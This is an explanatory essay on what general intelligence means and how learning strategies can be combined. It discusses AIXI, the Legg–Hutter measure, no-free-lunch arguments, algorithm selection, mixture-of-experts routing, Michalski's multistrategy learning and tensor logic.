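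Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's method from prediction to action in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. His agent, AIXI, considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and rules out those that conflict with its experience. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward across the remaining environments. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) suggests that optimal intelligence may be just this combination of optimal prediction and optimal choice.

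No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many environments and find the shortest program for each. It would also be a poor choice for most practical jobs. To drive a car, for example, it would have to learn about roads by driving on them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, since agents that start with a good deal of knowledge about Earth do better here.

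### Scoring an agent over all environments

Legg and Hutter use the same weighting to score any agent, π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> × *V*(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ. *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. *V*(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1.

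An example with three environments shows how the score favours breadth. Suppose their complexities are 3, 5 and 10 bits, so their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist scores about 0.001 if it earns the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing in the other two. A simple learner scores about 0.078, 80 times as much, if it earns half the reward in each of the two simpler environments and nothing in the third. Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue to score below a very basic learning program for this reason.

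Nobody can calculate the full score, because finding *K* exactly would mean running every shorter program to see whether it describes the same environment. Some of those programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify them. A search may find shorter programs, but in general it can't confirm that it has found the shortest. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), the measure is only a theoretical definition and isn't suitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter propose to estimate it by testing agents on a large sample of environments and replacing *K* with a measure of complexity that a computer can calculate because it also counts running time.

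The weighting also makes the measure an odd way to assess human abilities. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest. A hundred bits is about a dozen letters of ordinary text. Most jobs would take far more than that to describe, so competence at them would barely affect the score.

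A more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, fixes the language. The choice makes little difference to Kolmogorov complexity. A program for one machine will run on another with a translator in front of it, so switching machines adds at most the length of the translator. Switching also changes the number of errors in Solomonoff induction only by a constant.

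Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that a bad prior can permanently mislead an agent. They construct a reference machine that gives a very high weight to a world where the agent never gets any reward again if it departs from a certain policy, such as doing nothing. An AIXI that uses this machine follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from it. Since an agent learns only about the actions it takes, this AIXI never discovers that departing from the policy would not end its rewards. Predictors avoid this problem because they find out about their mistakes whatever they predict.

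On an ordinary reference machine, this AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value. An agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the highest if the machine is chosen to suit it. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is entirely subjective.

Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Limiting the length of the translators wouldn't exclude all the bad machines. If the agent abandons its policy only when the expected reward falls below 0.001, the rigged machine needs only 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. Bennett concludes more broadly that nobody can judge how intelligent software is without considering the hardware that runs it and the surroundings that determine whether it has succeeded.

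### Whether real problems have enough in common

A preference for simplicity helps a learner only if real problems are simple. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems are simple and that neural networks are also biased toward simple solutions.

Simple data are extremely rare among all possible data. At most one string of bits in 2<sup>*k*−1</sup> has a description that is *k* bits shorter than the string itself. If someone labels 1,000 mushrooms by tossing a coin, the chance that any program could shorten the list of labels by even 21 bits is less than one in a million. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on real datasets and used them to compress the labels. On most of the datasets, the compressed labels were much shorter than random labels could be, even with the size of the network included.

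They then took networks designed for images and trained them on tables of data about subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays. Each column became a pixel, although the arrangement of the pixels meant nothing. The networks still predicted well on new cases. A mathematical bound on their error, based only on how far the trained networks could be compressed, came close to the actual error, which suggests that a preference for simple rules explains most of the success.

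Language models show the same preference. Goldblum and colleagues gave GPT-3 number sequences produced by short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability it assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the formula, and larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly. Even untrained GPT-2 models, with random parameters, tended to produce simple sequences.

If one bias suits many problems, choosing a learner for each problem should be easy to automate. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if a program used 20,000 held-back examples to pick the best of 100 million models, the chosen model's error on new data would, with 99% probability, be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples. They also combined a small image network that does well on small datasets with a large one that does well on large datasets, and added a penalty for relying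 on the large one. The combination did about as well as the better network in each case.

This is good evidence against the popular reading of no free lunch, that every kind of problem needs its own specially designed learner. But it doesn't show that one learner is best at everything. The image networks did well on tables, but that doesn't mean they beat methods designed for tables. They were also trained separately on each dataset, so the experiment was about one design that can learn many tasks, not one trained system that can do them all.

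A pattern can be simple in Kolmogorov's sense, meaning that a short program can produce it, and still be too hard for a practical learner to find. A good cipher can be written as a short program, yet its output looks random to anyone without the key. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation on each input, so it can't carry out many simple procedures that need more steps.

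### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

In December 2025, two of the best-known AI researchers argued in public about whether people are general learners. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that people think of themselves as general, but that this is "simply an illusion". His main example was chess, which he argued people play badly compared with machines because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

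Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that the brain is general in the sense of a Turing machine, because its architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

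Hassabis's distinction is useful, but his appeal to Turing machines doesn't support it well. An ordinary laptop can also compute anything computable with enough time and memory, but that doesn't make it generally intelligent. Being able to run any program doesn't mean being able to find the right one from a reasonable amount of data, which takes a suitable inductive bias. His point about the invention of chess is stronger, because it concerns what people have done with limited time and memory.

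Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues argued in February 2026 that people can handle only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible problems, even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine. This is true, but it isn't much of a limitation, because almost all of those problems have no pattern to learn. A problem with 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion possible inputs, each of which could have either label. Almost every possible labelling would take about a billion bits to write down, so learning it would be like memorising a billion coin tosses. The fraction that matters is the share of structured or useful problems that people can learn, which Goldfeder and colleagues don't estimate.

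### The case for specialisation

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution specialised people in whatever helped them survive. Walking and seeing feel easier than chess because survival depended on them. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever, is good only by human standards, since it is now fairly easy to write a program that beats him. Other animals also have abilities that people lack, such as echolocation.

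Carlsen's losses to computers show that there is a low limit on how well humans can play chess, not on the range of things they can learn. People can learn chess even though evolution never prepared them for it, which is evidence of that range. Legg and Hutter point out that if somebody changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had done a lot of work on it.

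The paper then uses the no free lunch theorem to argue that an AI good at literally everything is infeasible and that specialists will win. The theorem supports the first claim only in a very weak sense, since it rules out a learner that is best on every conceivable problem, including patternless ones. It doesn't support the second, because under its assumptions a specialist also does no better than chance on average. Specialists have an advantage when they fit the problems they face, as in Wolpert's formula, but so does a broad learner that fits the whole range of human problems. The objection also fails against Legg and Hutter, whose definition the paper criticises as infeasible. They had already pointed out that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, which weights environments unequally.

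Having limited resources doesn't by itself favour specialists. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among an infinite number of unrelated tasks, each task gets almost nothing, so a system that concentrates on a few should beat it. But when tasks are related, the energy used to learn one can also help with the others. In the earlier count, 100 tasks that shared ten features needed 110 examples each, or 11,000 in total. With the same data, a learner that took the tasks separately could master only 11 of them. Sharing has limits, since tasks can also interfere with one another (negative transfer).

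Goldfeder and colleagues add that planning is intractable in the worst case, so nobody should expect to achieve competence in arbitrary environments with little computation. This is a sound objection to universal intelligence, but it is weaker against human-level breadth, because people can't solve the worst cases either.

The paper's best-known example is that one AI should fold proteins and a different one should fold laundry. It argues that a single system is highly unlikely to beat the best specialist at both. It cites AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which made dramatic progress with a design and training tailored to that problem. AlphaFold's success shows that specialising worked, but it doesn't test whether a broader system with the same resources would have done worse. The prediction is still plausible, since there is little reason to expect protein data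 to help much with folding laundry.

Even if the prediction is right, it concerns the wrong standard. A definition based on human-level breadth requires a machine to do people's tasks about as well as they do, including folding laundry if physical tasks count. It doesn't require the machine to beat AlphaFold, which no person can do unaided. Goldfeder and colleagues allow that one system could match the specialists if it specialised internally, for instance by sending different inputs to different parts of a network (a mixture of experts). Someone testing for breadth would have no reason to object to that design.

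Human specialisation therefore matters much less to the definition of AGI than the paper suggests. Even if people are specialised and "general" overstates the range of things they can do, a machine that matched them across that range would be just as capable under a different name. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues as inconsistent, mainly because human cognition isn't truly general. They anticipate the objection that this is only semantics and reply that words matter when they set a field's goal. Their better point is that a purely human target leaves out useful things that people can't do.

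### Trade-offs between abilities

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, goes further than LeCun. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, she says that general intelligence doesn't exist, "artificial or natural". Different problems need different abilities, and some of those abilities conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, but their rapidly changing minds make them poor long-term planners.

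If such trade-offs are common, no system can be the best at everything. But human-level breadth requires only that a system match people at each task, and people face the same trade-offs. A machine may also be able to avoid them in ways a brain can't, such as by running a fast-changing copy of itself for learning and a stable copy for planning.

Intelligence test results seem to contradict Gopnik. If abilities mainly competed with one another, we might expect people who were good at one thing to be worse at others, but people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on other kinds too. Many psychologists attribute this to a general factor, *g*. Legg and Hutter quote a statement signed by 52 experts that describes intelligence as "a very general mental capability".

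Abilities could compete within each person and still be positively correlated across people, if differences in health or schooling raise or lower all of them together. Similarly, money spent on a house isn't available for a car, yet people with expensive houses tend to have expensive cars, because some people have more money than others.

The correlations don't prove that a single general ability exists, either. Suppose memory, speed and vocabulary vary independently and equally. One test measures memory plus speed, another speed plus vocabulary, and a third memory plus vocabulary. Any two tests share one of their two abilities, so their scores have a correlation of 0.5, and a statistician would find a general factor even though none of the three abilities is general. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argues on different grounds that the tests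 capture current cultural values and conditions. Schoolchildren now learn calculus and programming, which were out of reach for people a few centuries ago, but that doesn't make them more intelligent than their ancestors.

*g* describes differences between people, not the breadth of what a typical person can do. If everyone had the same abilities, *g* would disappear, but people would be just as versatile. We also can't assume that the correlations behind *g* hold for machines. Legg and Hutter point out that a computer could get a respectable IQ score using a collection of programs written for standard test questions, yet be almost useless at anything else.

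### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system would qualify if it could adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. They would measure progress by how quickly the system learns new skills. They consider this closest to Chollet's definition, but object to calling it general and to using human performance as the benchmark.

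The proposal's emphasis on learning is an advantage because a system that learns tasks when it needs them doesn't have to master everything beforehand. This makes the argument about finite energy much weaker against it. The proposal also covers valuable abilities that no person has.

Surpassing people at "any task humans can do" demands more breadth than most definitions of AGI, because it covers the entire human range. A system that met this standard could also match people across most cognitive tasks once it had time to adapt, and would then count as AGI in the usual sense. Taken literally, the standard is impossible to meet for some simple tasks. At noughts and crosses, a careful person always draws against a perfect opponent, and no machine can do better.

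Speed of learning is also harder to measure than the paper implies. One system might learn languages in a day and laundry in a year, while another does the reverse. Ranking them requires deciding which tasks to test and how much each one counts, a problem Legg and Hutter tried to solve with 2<sup>−*K*</sup>. For tasks beyond human ability, the definition relies on "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues leave others to define. They reject OpenAI's definition because testing it would require an ever-growing set of tasks, but their own has much the same difficulty.

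The definition doesn't prescribe a design, but the paper recommends combining self-supervised learning with world models, which predict how a situation will change and so let a system plan. It is sceptical of language models that produce their output one piece at a time, because errors accumulate. If each step has a 1% chance of error, the chance of 100 correct steps is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't correct them, so it doesn't apply to a model that checks and revises its work.

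Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that any single architecture will be enough. They describe the brain as "a system of systems" and expect fast adaptation to need a variety of models, which engineers would combine deliberately. They also accept the bitter lesson, the observation that methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods built on expert knowledge. In their view, a protein-folding system will need less built-in knowledge of biology as computing power grows, but it will still benefit from working only on proteins.

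## How can several learning strategies be combined in one system?

Goldfeder and colleagues call the brain a "system of systems", and engineers could build such a system in different ways. In some designs, a controller picks one of several separate programs to run, and the programs never exchange anything. In others, the methods take turns on a single problem or merge into one method. Designs that combine the methods more closely can solve problems that the looser ones can't, but they are harder to build.

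### Picking one method for each problem

In 1976, John Rice posed the algorithm selection problem, which is to choose, for each problem, the algorithm that will do best on it. COSEAL's *Algorithm Selection*, a summary from a research network on the subject, states this formally. We have a set of problems, a probability distribution over them, a set of algorithms, and a measure *m*(*i*, *a*) of how well algorithm *a* does on problem *i*. We want a rule *s* that picks an algorithm *s*(*i*) for each problem, so that the average of *m*(*i*, *s*(*i*)) over the distribution is as good as possible. Since trying every algorithm would defeat the purpose, the rule normally relies on features of the problem that are quick to compute.

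SATzilla, a program that Xu, Hutter and colleagues describe in *SATzilla* (2011), does this for the satisfiability problem, or SAT. Solving a SAT problem means determining whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. Engineers can express many planning, scheduling and verification problems in this form. Dozens of SAT solvers exist, and none is best on every problem. The table gives the share of problems that each of four solvers finished within 20 minutes, excluding problems that none of the seven solvers tested could solve.

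| Solver | Random | Handmade | Industrial | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March_dl04 | 85% | 80% | 42% | 73% |
| Minisat 2.0 | 62% | 73% | 76% | 69% |
| Eureka | 40% | 59% | 84% | 57% |
| Kcnfs06 | 81% | 33% | 13% | 50% |

People usually adopt only the solver with the best average, which here is March_dl04. This leaves out Eureka, which is twice as successful on industrial problems.

To build SATzilla, Xu and colleagues ran every solver on a set of training problems and recorded the times. They also computed 48 features of each problem, such as the number of variables and the progress a solver makes in a one-second trial. They then fitted a regression for each solver to predict the logarithm of its running time from these features. Given a new problem, SATzilla first runs one or two solvers for a few seconds in case the problem is easy. If that fails, it computes the features and runs the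 solver with the shortest predicted time. If the features take too long to compute, as they did for 19% of the industrial problems, it uses a backup solver chosen in advance.

On a mixture of all three kinds of problem, SATzilla took 159 seconds on average, compared with 389 for March_dl04, and solved 20% more problems. It also won three gold medals at the 2007 SAT Competition. However, removing a solver from the system can improve its results, because its predictions are imperfect and it might have chosen that solver when another was better.

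Xu and colleagues compare SATzilla with an oracle, an imaginary selector that always picks the fastest solver and spends no time deciding. No selector that runs one solver per problem can outperform the oracle, but even the oracle can't solve a problem that none of the solvers can solve.

The algorithms can themselves be learning methods. According to *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on meta-learning for algorithm selection* (2009), machine learning researchers began to treat algorithm selection as a learning task in the early 1990s, and developed meta-learning to study which learning algorithms suit which classification problems. A meta-learner might learn, for example, that neural networks do better on large sets of mushroom photographs and nearest-neighbour methods on small ones.

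### Weighing several answers

Aggregation runs all the methods and combines their answers. In stacking, which David Wolpert proposed in 1992, a second model learns how much weight to give each answer.

The second learner must not train on predictions that the other methods made for their own training examples, because a method that had merely memorised those examples would look perfect. One solution is to divide the data into five parts, train each method on four of them, and record its predictions for the fifth. After five rounds, with a different part held back each time, every example has predictions from models that were not trained on it. The second learner trains on these predictions and the true answers. The original methods then train again on all the data for use in the final system.

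Suppose two programs forecast tomorrow's temperature. Their forecasts are right on average, but program A's errors have a standard deviation of 2 degrees and program B's have one of 4 degrees. If the errors are unrelated and A gets weight *w*, the variance of the combined error is:

4*w*<sup>2</sup> + 16(1 − *w*)<sup>2</sup>

The variance is smallest when *w* is 0.8, where it is 3.2 and the standard deviation is about 1.8 degrees. The combination is therefore better than A alone, even though B is much worse than A. Equal weights would give a standard deviation of 2.2 degrees, which is worse than using A alone, so it is worth learning the weights.

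Aggregation can thus beat the oracle that limits selection, because it can produce an answer that none of the parts gave. But the gain depends on the parts making different mistakes. If B's error were always twice A's and in the same direction, any average of the two would be worse than A. The answers also have to be things we can sensibly mix, such as numbers, probabilities or votes, whereas two proofs that fail at different steps can't be averaged into a correct one.

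### Routing inside a neural network

The weights in the temperature example are the same every day, but a mixture of experts calculates new weights for each input. Many large language models now use this design. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At certain layers, a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts.

The router gives expert *i* a score *h*<sub>*i*</sub> by multiplying the token's internal representation, *x*, by a matrix of learned weights. As Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) set out in *RouterInterp*, a softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

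*g*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) = exp(*h*<sub>*i*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*h*<sub>*j*</sub>)

The layer keeps only the *k* experts with the largest weights, and its output is the weighted sum of their outputs:

*y* = Σ *g*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) × *E*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*)

*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) describes a mixture-of-experts layer that adds random noise to the experts' scores and discards all but the highest-scoring experts before the softmax, so that the remaining weights still add up to 1. Suppose, ignoring the noise, that three experts have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and the layer keeps the top two. Their weights are then 0.73 and 0.27. If these two experts output 10 and 20, the layer outputs 12.7 and does not run the third expert.

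The main benefit is less computation, because a model can store far more than it uses on any one input. Lasy and colleagues cite designs that use only 2% to 15% of their parameters each time. Without correction, routers tend to send everything to the same few experts, and the others learn little. Developers usually counter this by penalising uneven use.

Training also gives the router no direct information about the routes it didn't take, because the loss scores only the experts that processed the token, as Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*. When they updated only the router in the final layer of two models, the models' results on competition mathematics changed. At least some of the models' failures therefore seem to come from using the wrong experts rather than from lacking good ones.

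### What the experts specialise in

Despite their name, the experts in a mixture-of-experts model don't necessarily specialize in subjects such as medicine or law. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) found no such division in Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral. Scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy texts all used nearly the same mix of experts, though consecutive tokens often went to the same expert.

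Mixtral may be a poor guide to other models. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, think its experts show little specialisation because of "sparse upcycling", which starts the experts as copies of an existing network. In many other models, text from different fields uses noticeably different experts. Wang and colleagues explain that the router only multiplies a token's representation by a matrix, so tokens with similar representations must get similar scores. Any specialisation therefore comes from how the whole network represents text, and it need not match human categories. When different models answered the same mathematics question, their patterns of expert use overlapped by about 60%, no more than for different questions.

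Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, used a language model to label hundreds of experts and found that they did jobs much narrower than a subject, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Lasy and colleagues instead found that each expert did several unrelated jobs. For each expert in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, they took the 20 text features that best predicted its use and grouped them by meaning. The features fell into 11.3 groups on average, whereas an expert in a single subject would have had one group and a random set of features about 16.6. The results may differ partly because Herbst and colleagues concentrated on text where an expert had a large effect on the output, rather than on all the text the router sent it.

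Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied individual neurons inside the experts. For subjects such as medicine, mathematics and code, they identified the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most. Two samples of text from the same subject shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different subjects shared 15% to 24%. Chance would give about 6%. Each subject's neurons were spread across experts that also served other subjects, but the router tended to select experts that held more than their share of that subject's neurons.

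This is the most convincing account so far, because it explains why some researchers find experts that specialize by subject and others don't. The models divide work by subject, but among parts of experts rather than whole experts.

A mixture of experts is a weak example of combining learning strategies. Its experts learn different skills, but they usually have the same design and all learn by gradient descent on the same loss.

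### Choosing the kind of inference

Ryszard Michalski, a computer scientist at George Mason University, wanted a machine that could switch between learning strategies as a person does. In his *Introduction* (1993) to a journal issue on the subject, he grants that systems with one strategy can be very effective on narrowly defined problems, but argues that many real problems are too varied for them. In *Inferential Theory of Learning as a Conceptual Basis for Multistrategy Learning* (1993), he proposes "multistrategy task-adaptive learning", in which the system picks its strategy based on the new input, what it already knows, and what it is trying to learn.

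Michalski relates the main kinds of inference through a single formula, in which a premise *P* and background knowledge *BK* together imply a consequence *C*:

*P* + *BK* ⇒ *C*

Deduction works forwards from *P* to *C*, while induction works backwards from *C* to a *P* that would account for it. Induction is generalisation when the new premise extends a statement to more things, such as from one mushroom to all mushrooms. It is abduction when the new premise explains the observation, as when a detective infers a burglar from a broken window.

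Abduction can go badly wrong. In Michalski's example, it suggests that a green pencil might be grass, because grass is green. He therefore gives each rule two strengths, one for each direction. "Grass is green" is strong when inferring from grass to green, but extremely weak when inferring from green to grass, because so many other things are green.

When an input arrives, the system first works out how it relates to existing knowledge. There are five cases.

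- If the input is new and has no logical connection to what the system knows, the system looks for similar cases and tries to generalise from them.
- If the input follows from existing knowledge or implies part of it, the system uses deduction to build an explanation, and may store the result as a shortcut. Soar, a cognitive architecture, has a similar mechanism.
- If the input contradicts a belief, the system narrows the belief so that the two no longer conflict. It leaves the belief alone if the input is doubtful or the change would be too disruptive.
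- If the input only resembles something familiar, the system draws an analogy. A lamp is like the sun in that both produce light.
- If the system already knows the input, it adjusts its confidence.

### Learning what a cup is

Michalski uses a cup to show that the right strategy depends on which of three pieces of knowledge the learner has and which it wants. The first is a definition, which states that a cup is an open vessel that is stable and can be lifted. The second is a set of rules that link these functions to visible features. A vessel is open if it curves upwards, stable if it has a flat bottom, and liftable if it is light and has a handle. The third is an example, a light red glass cup that belongs to Michalski and has a flat bottom and a handle.

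| The learner has | It wants | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Example, linking rules | The functions of this particular cup | Deduction |
| Example, linking rules, definition | A visual checklist for cups | Deduction |
| Several examples and little else | A visual checklist for cups | Induction |
| Examples, linking rules | The definition | Induction |
| Examples, definition | The linking rules | Abduction |

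With the linking rules, the learner can deduce that this cup is open, stable and liftable. If it also has the definition, it can trace which visible features made the object qualify and deduce a checklist from this one example: the object curves upwards, has a flat bottom, is light and has a handle. The checklist leaves out the colour and the owner because no rule uses them.

A learner without the rules and definition has to compare many cups. If it has only seen red ones, it can't tell whether a cup must be red. George Mason University's project summary, *multistrategy task-adaptive learning*, makes the same distinction. It calls learning "empirical" when the learner knows little about the subject, and "analytic" when the learner knows enough in principle but not in a convenient form.

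The strategies are more powerful when used in sequence. Suppose a learner has the example and the definition and wants the checklist, but has no rules linking functions to features. It can't deduce the checklist from what it has. But it can use abduction to guess that the flat bottom makes the cup stable and the handle makes it liftable, then deduce the checklist from those guesses. A wrong guess, such as that cups are liftable because they are red, would make the checklist wrong too.

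Michalski treats analogy as a combination of induction and deduction. In his example, the United States built national highways, which improved communication and were good for the country. It is now considering a national computer network, which would also improve communication. The inductive step is to suppose that the two projects are alike in their effect on the country as well as on communication. The deductive step is to conclude that the network will be good for the country too.

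Michalski described his approach as still needing "a proof of concept", so the cup example illustrates how the method should work but is not evidence of how well it works. The full system would also manage a network of goals and store different types of knowledge together. Michalski called building it a long-term aim.

### What taking turns adds

A made-up comparison shows how much interleaving, or switching between methods within a problem, can add to selection. The system has an image network that names mushrooms from photographs, a rule engine that works out whether a named mushroom is safe, and a route planner. There are 100 tasks of each of four types. In the last type, the system gets a photograph of the mushrooms at one spot on a map and must plan the shortest walk, stopping there only if the mushrooms are safe to eat. The table shows how many tasks each approach solves.

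| Task | Image network | Rule engine | Route planner | Perfect selection | Interleaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a mushroom | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Judge a named mushroom | 0 | 95 | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| Plan a route | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Plan a walk from a photograph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| Average | 22.5 | 23.8 | 20 | 66.3 | 83.3 |

Perfect selection nearly triples the average of the best single solver, but it solves none of the tasks of the last type, because it has to give the whole task to one solver. Voting wouldn't help either, since none of the three solvers can propose a walk. Interleaving passes the name from the image network to the rule engine, and the verdict from the rule engine to the planner. If mistakes at each step are independent and always ruin the result, interleaving succeeds with probability 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 68%.

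Selection could do just as well if somebody built the three-step sequence in advance and added it to the portfolio as a fourth solver. The advantage of interleaving is therefore in handling sequences that nobody built in advance, an ability that a test of breadth on surprise tasks would measure.

One difficulty is that the number of possible sequences multiplies with every step, as it does in search, so the controller needs a good way to choose the next step. Errors also accumulate unless the system can check results and go back. The parts also need a common format, because the rule engine couldn't use the image network's output if it were only a list of numbers.

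Interleaving can happen on very different scales. AlphaGo alternates between search and its networks' estimates while choosing a single move, and a language model that uses a calculator halfway through an answer also interleaves two methods.

### Merging the methods into one

In his 2015 book *The Master Algorithm*, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos divided machine learning into five schools. Symbolists learn rules by running deduction backwards, connectionists adjust the connections in neural networks, evolutionaries breed and select programs, Bayesians update probabilities, and analogisers generalise from similar cases. Each school favours its own algorithm, but Domingos argued that a single "master algorithm" could do the work of all five and learn anything that can be learned from data.

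In *Tensor Logic* (2025), Domingos proposes a programming language that could bring several of the schools together. Its basis is that logical rules and neural networks use much the same arithmetic. Take this rule:

*x* is an aunt of *z* if *x* is a sister of some *y*, and *y* is a parent of *z*

We can store each relation as a table of ones and zeros (a simple tensor, or grid of numbers). *S*<sub>*xy*</sub> is 1 if *x* is a sister of *y*, and *P*<sub>*yz*</sub> is 1 if *y* is a parent of *z*. The rule then becomes an equation:

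*A*<sub>*xz*</sub> = *H*(Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *S*<sub>*xy*</sub> × *P*<sub>*yz*</sub>)

Here *H* is a step function that turns any positive number into 1 and everything else into 0. If Ann is Bob's sister and Bob is Carl's parent, the product for *y* = Bob is 1 × 1, so *A* is 1 and Ann is Carl's aunt. The step function matters when several routes lead to the same conclusion. If we can fly from London to Sydney through either Dubai or Singapore, the sum for "reachable with one stop" is 2, and *H* reduces it to 1.

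An artificial neuron does the same thing. It multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a function such as *H*. Domingos concludes that the two differ only in the type of number they use. He writes neural networks, logic programs, kernel machines (which classify by similarity) and probabilistic models as equations of this kind. These cover four of the schools, but not evolutionary search.

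Domingos also describes a way to move gradually between deduction and analogy. The program represents each object by a list of learned numbers, and similar objects have similar lists. An object can then "borrow" conclusions from others in proportion to their similarity. For example, a program that knows robins lay eggs could infer that thrushes probably do too. A "temperature" setting controls the amount of borrowing. According to Domingos, the program only deduces when the temperature is zero, so it can't make things up as language models do. But at zero temperature his formula turns every positive similarity into 1, so blocking all borrowing seems to require a threshold that an object reaches only when compared with itself.

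Shah and Zadrozny (2026) tested the idea in *Implementing Tensor Logic*. They started with 1,727 parent–child links from the Bible and applied the rule for ancestors as a matrix multiplication until no new links appeared. After 74 rounds, they had 33,945 ancestor links, and the result passed all their checks for logical consistency. They then trained a small model on which city is the capital of which country and which region each country is in. The model had never seen a city paired with a continent, but it gave the right continent for all seven cities they list by chaining the two relations.

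Tensor logic did less well on a standard test of predicting missing facts in a database of 14,541 entities. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so a correct answer ranked second earns 0.5. It scored 0.307, similar to a simple older method (0.29) and well below the best method (0.478). It scored 0.335 on 1,000 questions that required two chained relations, although Shah and Zadrozny had selected questions for which a suitable chain existed.

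These experiments support the arithmetic, but they are far from demonstrating a master algorithm. Their only logic is Datalog, a simple language far less expressive than full first-order logic. A shared notation also doesn't provide a shared way of learning. Programmers can write the algorithms of all five schools in Python, and nobody thinks this unifies them. Tensor logic offers more than Python because gradient descent can adjust the numbers in any of its equations, whether they began as rules or as a network. But a person still has to choose the equations, and Shah and Zadrozny leave learning the equations' structure to future work.

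### Tasks nobody foresaw

A combined system can fail on a new task even when its parts are good enough, because it must also decide how to use them. *Algorithm Selection for Search*, a survey, cites a proof that algorithm selection is undecidable in general, so no program can always choose correctly. It adds that a selection rule that generalises well may be preferable to the one with the best measured performance.

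Selecting among strategies works only if the features used to choose remain informative on new problems. SATzilla's predictions depend on counts of variables and clauses, which a photograph doesn't have. Even among SAT problems, there is no particular reason to expect a selector trained on random formulas to choose well on industrial ones.

Stacked weights can make predictions worse when circumstances change. Suppose the two weather programs move to a mountain, where the standard deviation of A's errors rises to 6 degrees while B's stays at 4. The old weights of 0.8 and 0.2 now give a standard deviation of about 4.9 degrees, worse than B alone. To adjust the weights, the second learner would need either data from the mountain or some feature, such as altitude, that had predicted A's errors elsewhere.

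A router always sends each token to some expert, even when none is suitable, because its weights add up to 1. The size of those weights may still help detect unfamiliar input. When Wang and colleagues shuffled or reversed ordinary text, the routers' largest weights fell, so the choice of experts became less decisive. A system that used this to detect unfamiliar input would still need a method for handling it.

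Interleaving has the best chance of handling an unexpected problem because it can combine existing parts in new orders. The controller must recognise, partway through a problem, what is missing and which part could supply it. Michalski's five cases give the controller a response to any input, but if the input is wholly unfamiliar, it may only store it. A fully unified learner has no separate controller, so its success on a new task depends on whether its single inductive bias suits that task.

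Baxter's guarantee applies to a learned combining rule as it does to any other learner, and covers only tasks from the same environment as the training tasks. How well the rule works on other tasks depends on what was learned. "Send industrial formulas to Eureka" is useless outside SAT, but "check each result before using it in the next step" would help with almost any multi-step task.

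## What have architectures built on this idea achieved?

Several research programmes have tried to reach general intelligence by building one system out of many parts that help each other. Marvin Minsky put the idea most plainly in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He argued that a mind consists of many small processes, called agents, none of which is intelligent on its own. In his example of a child building a tower of blocks, one agent activates others to start the tower, add blocks and decide when to stop. The agent that adds blocks then activates others to find a block, pick it up and put it down. Minsky thought intelligence comes from the variety of agents and the way they are organised, rather than from any single principle.

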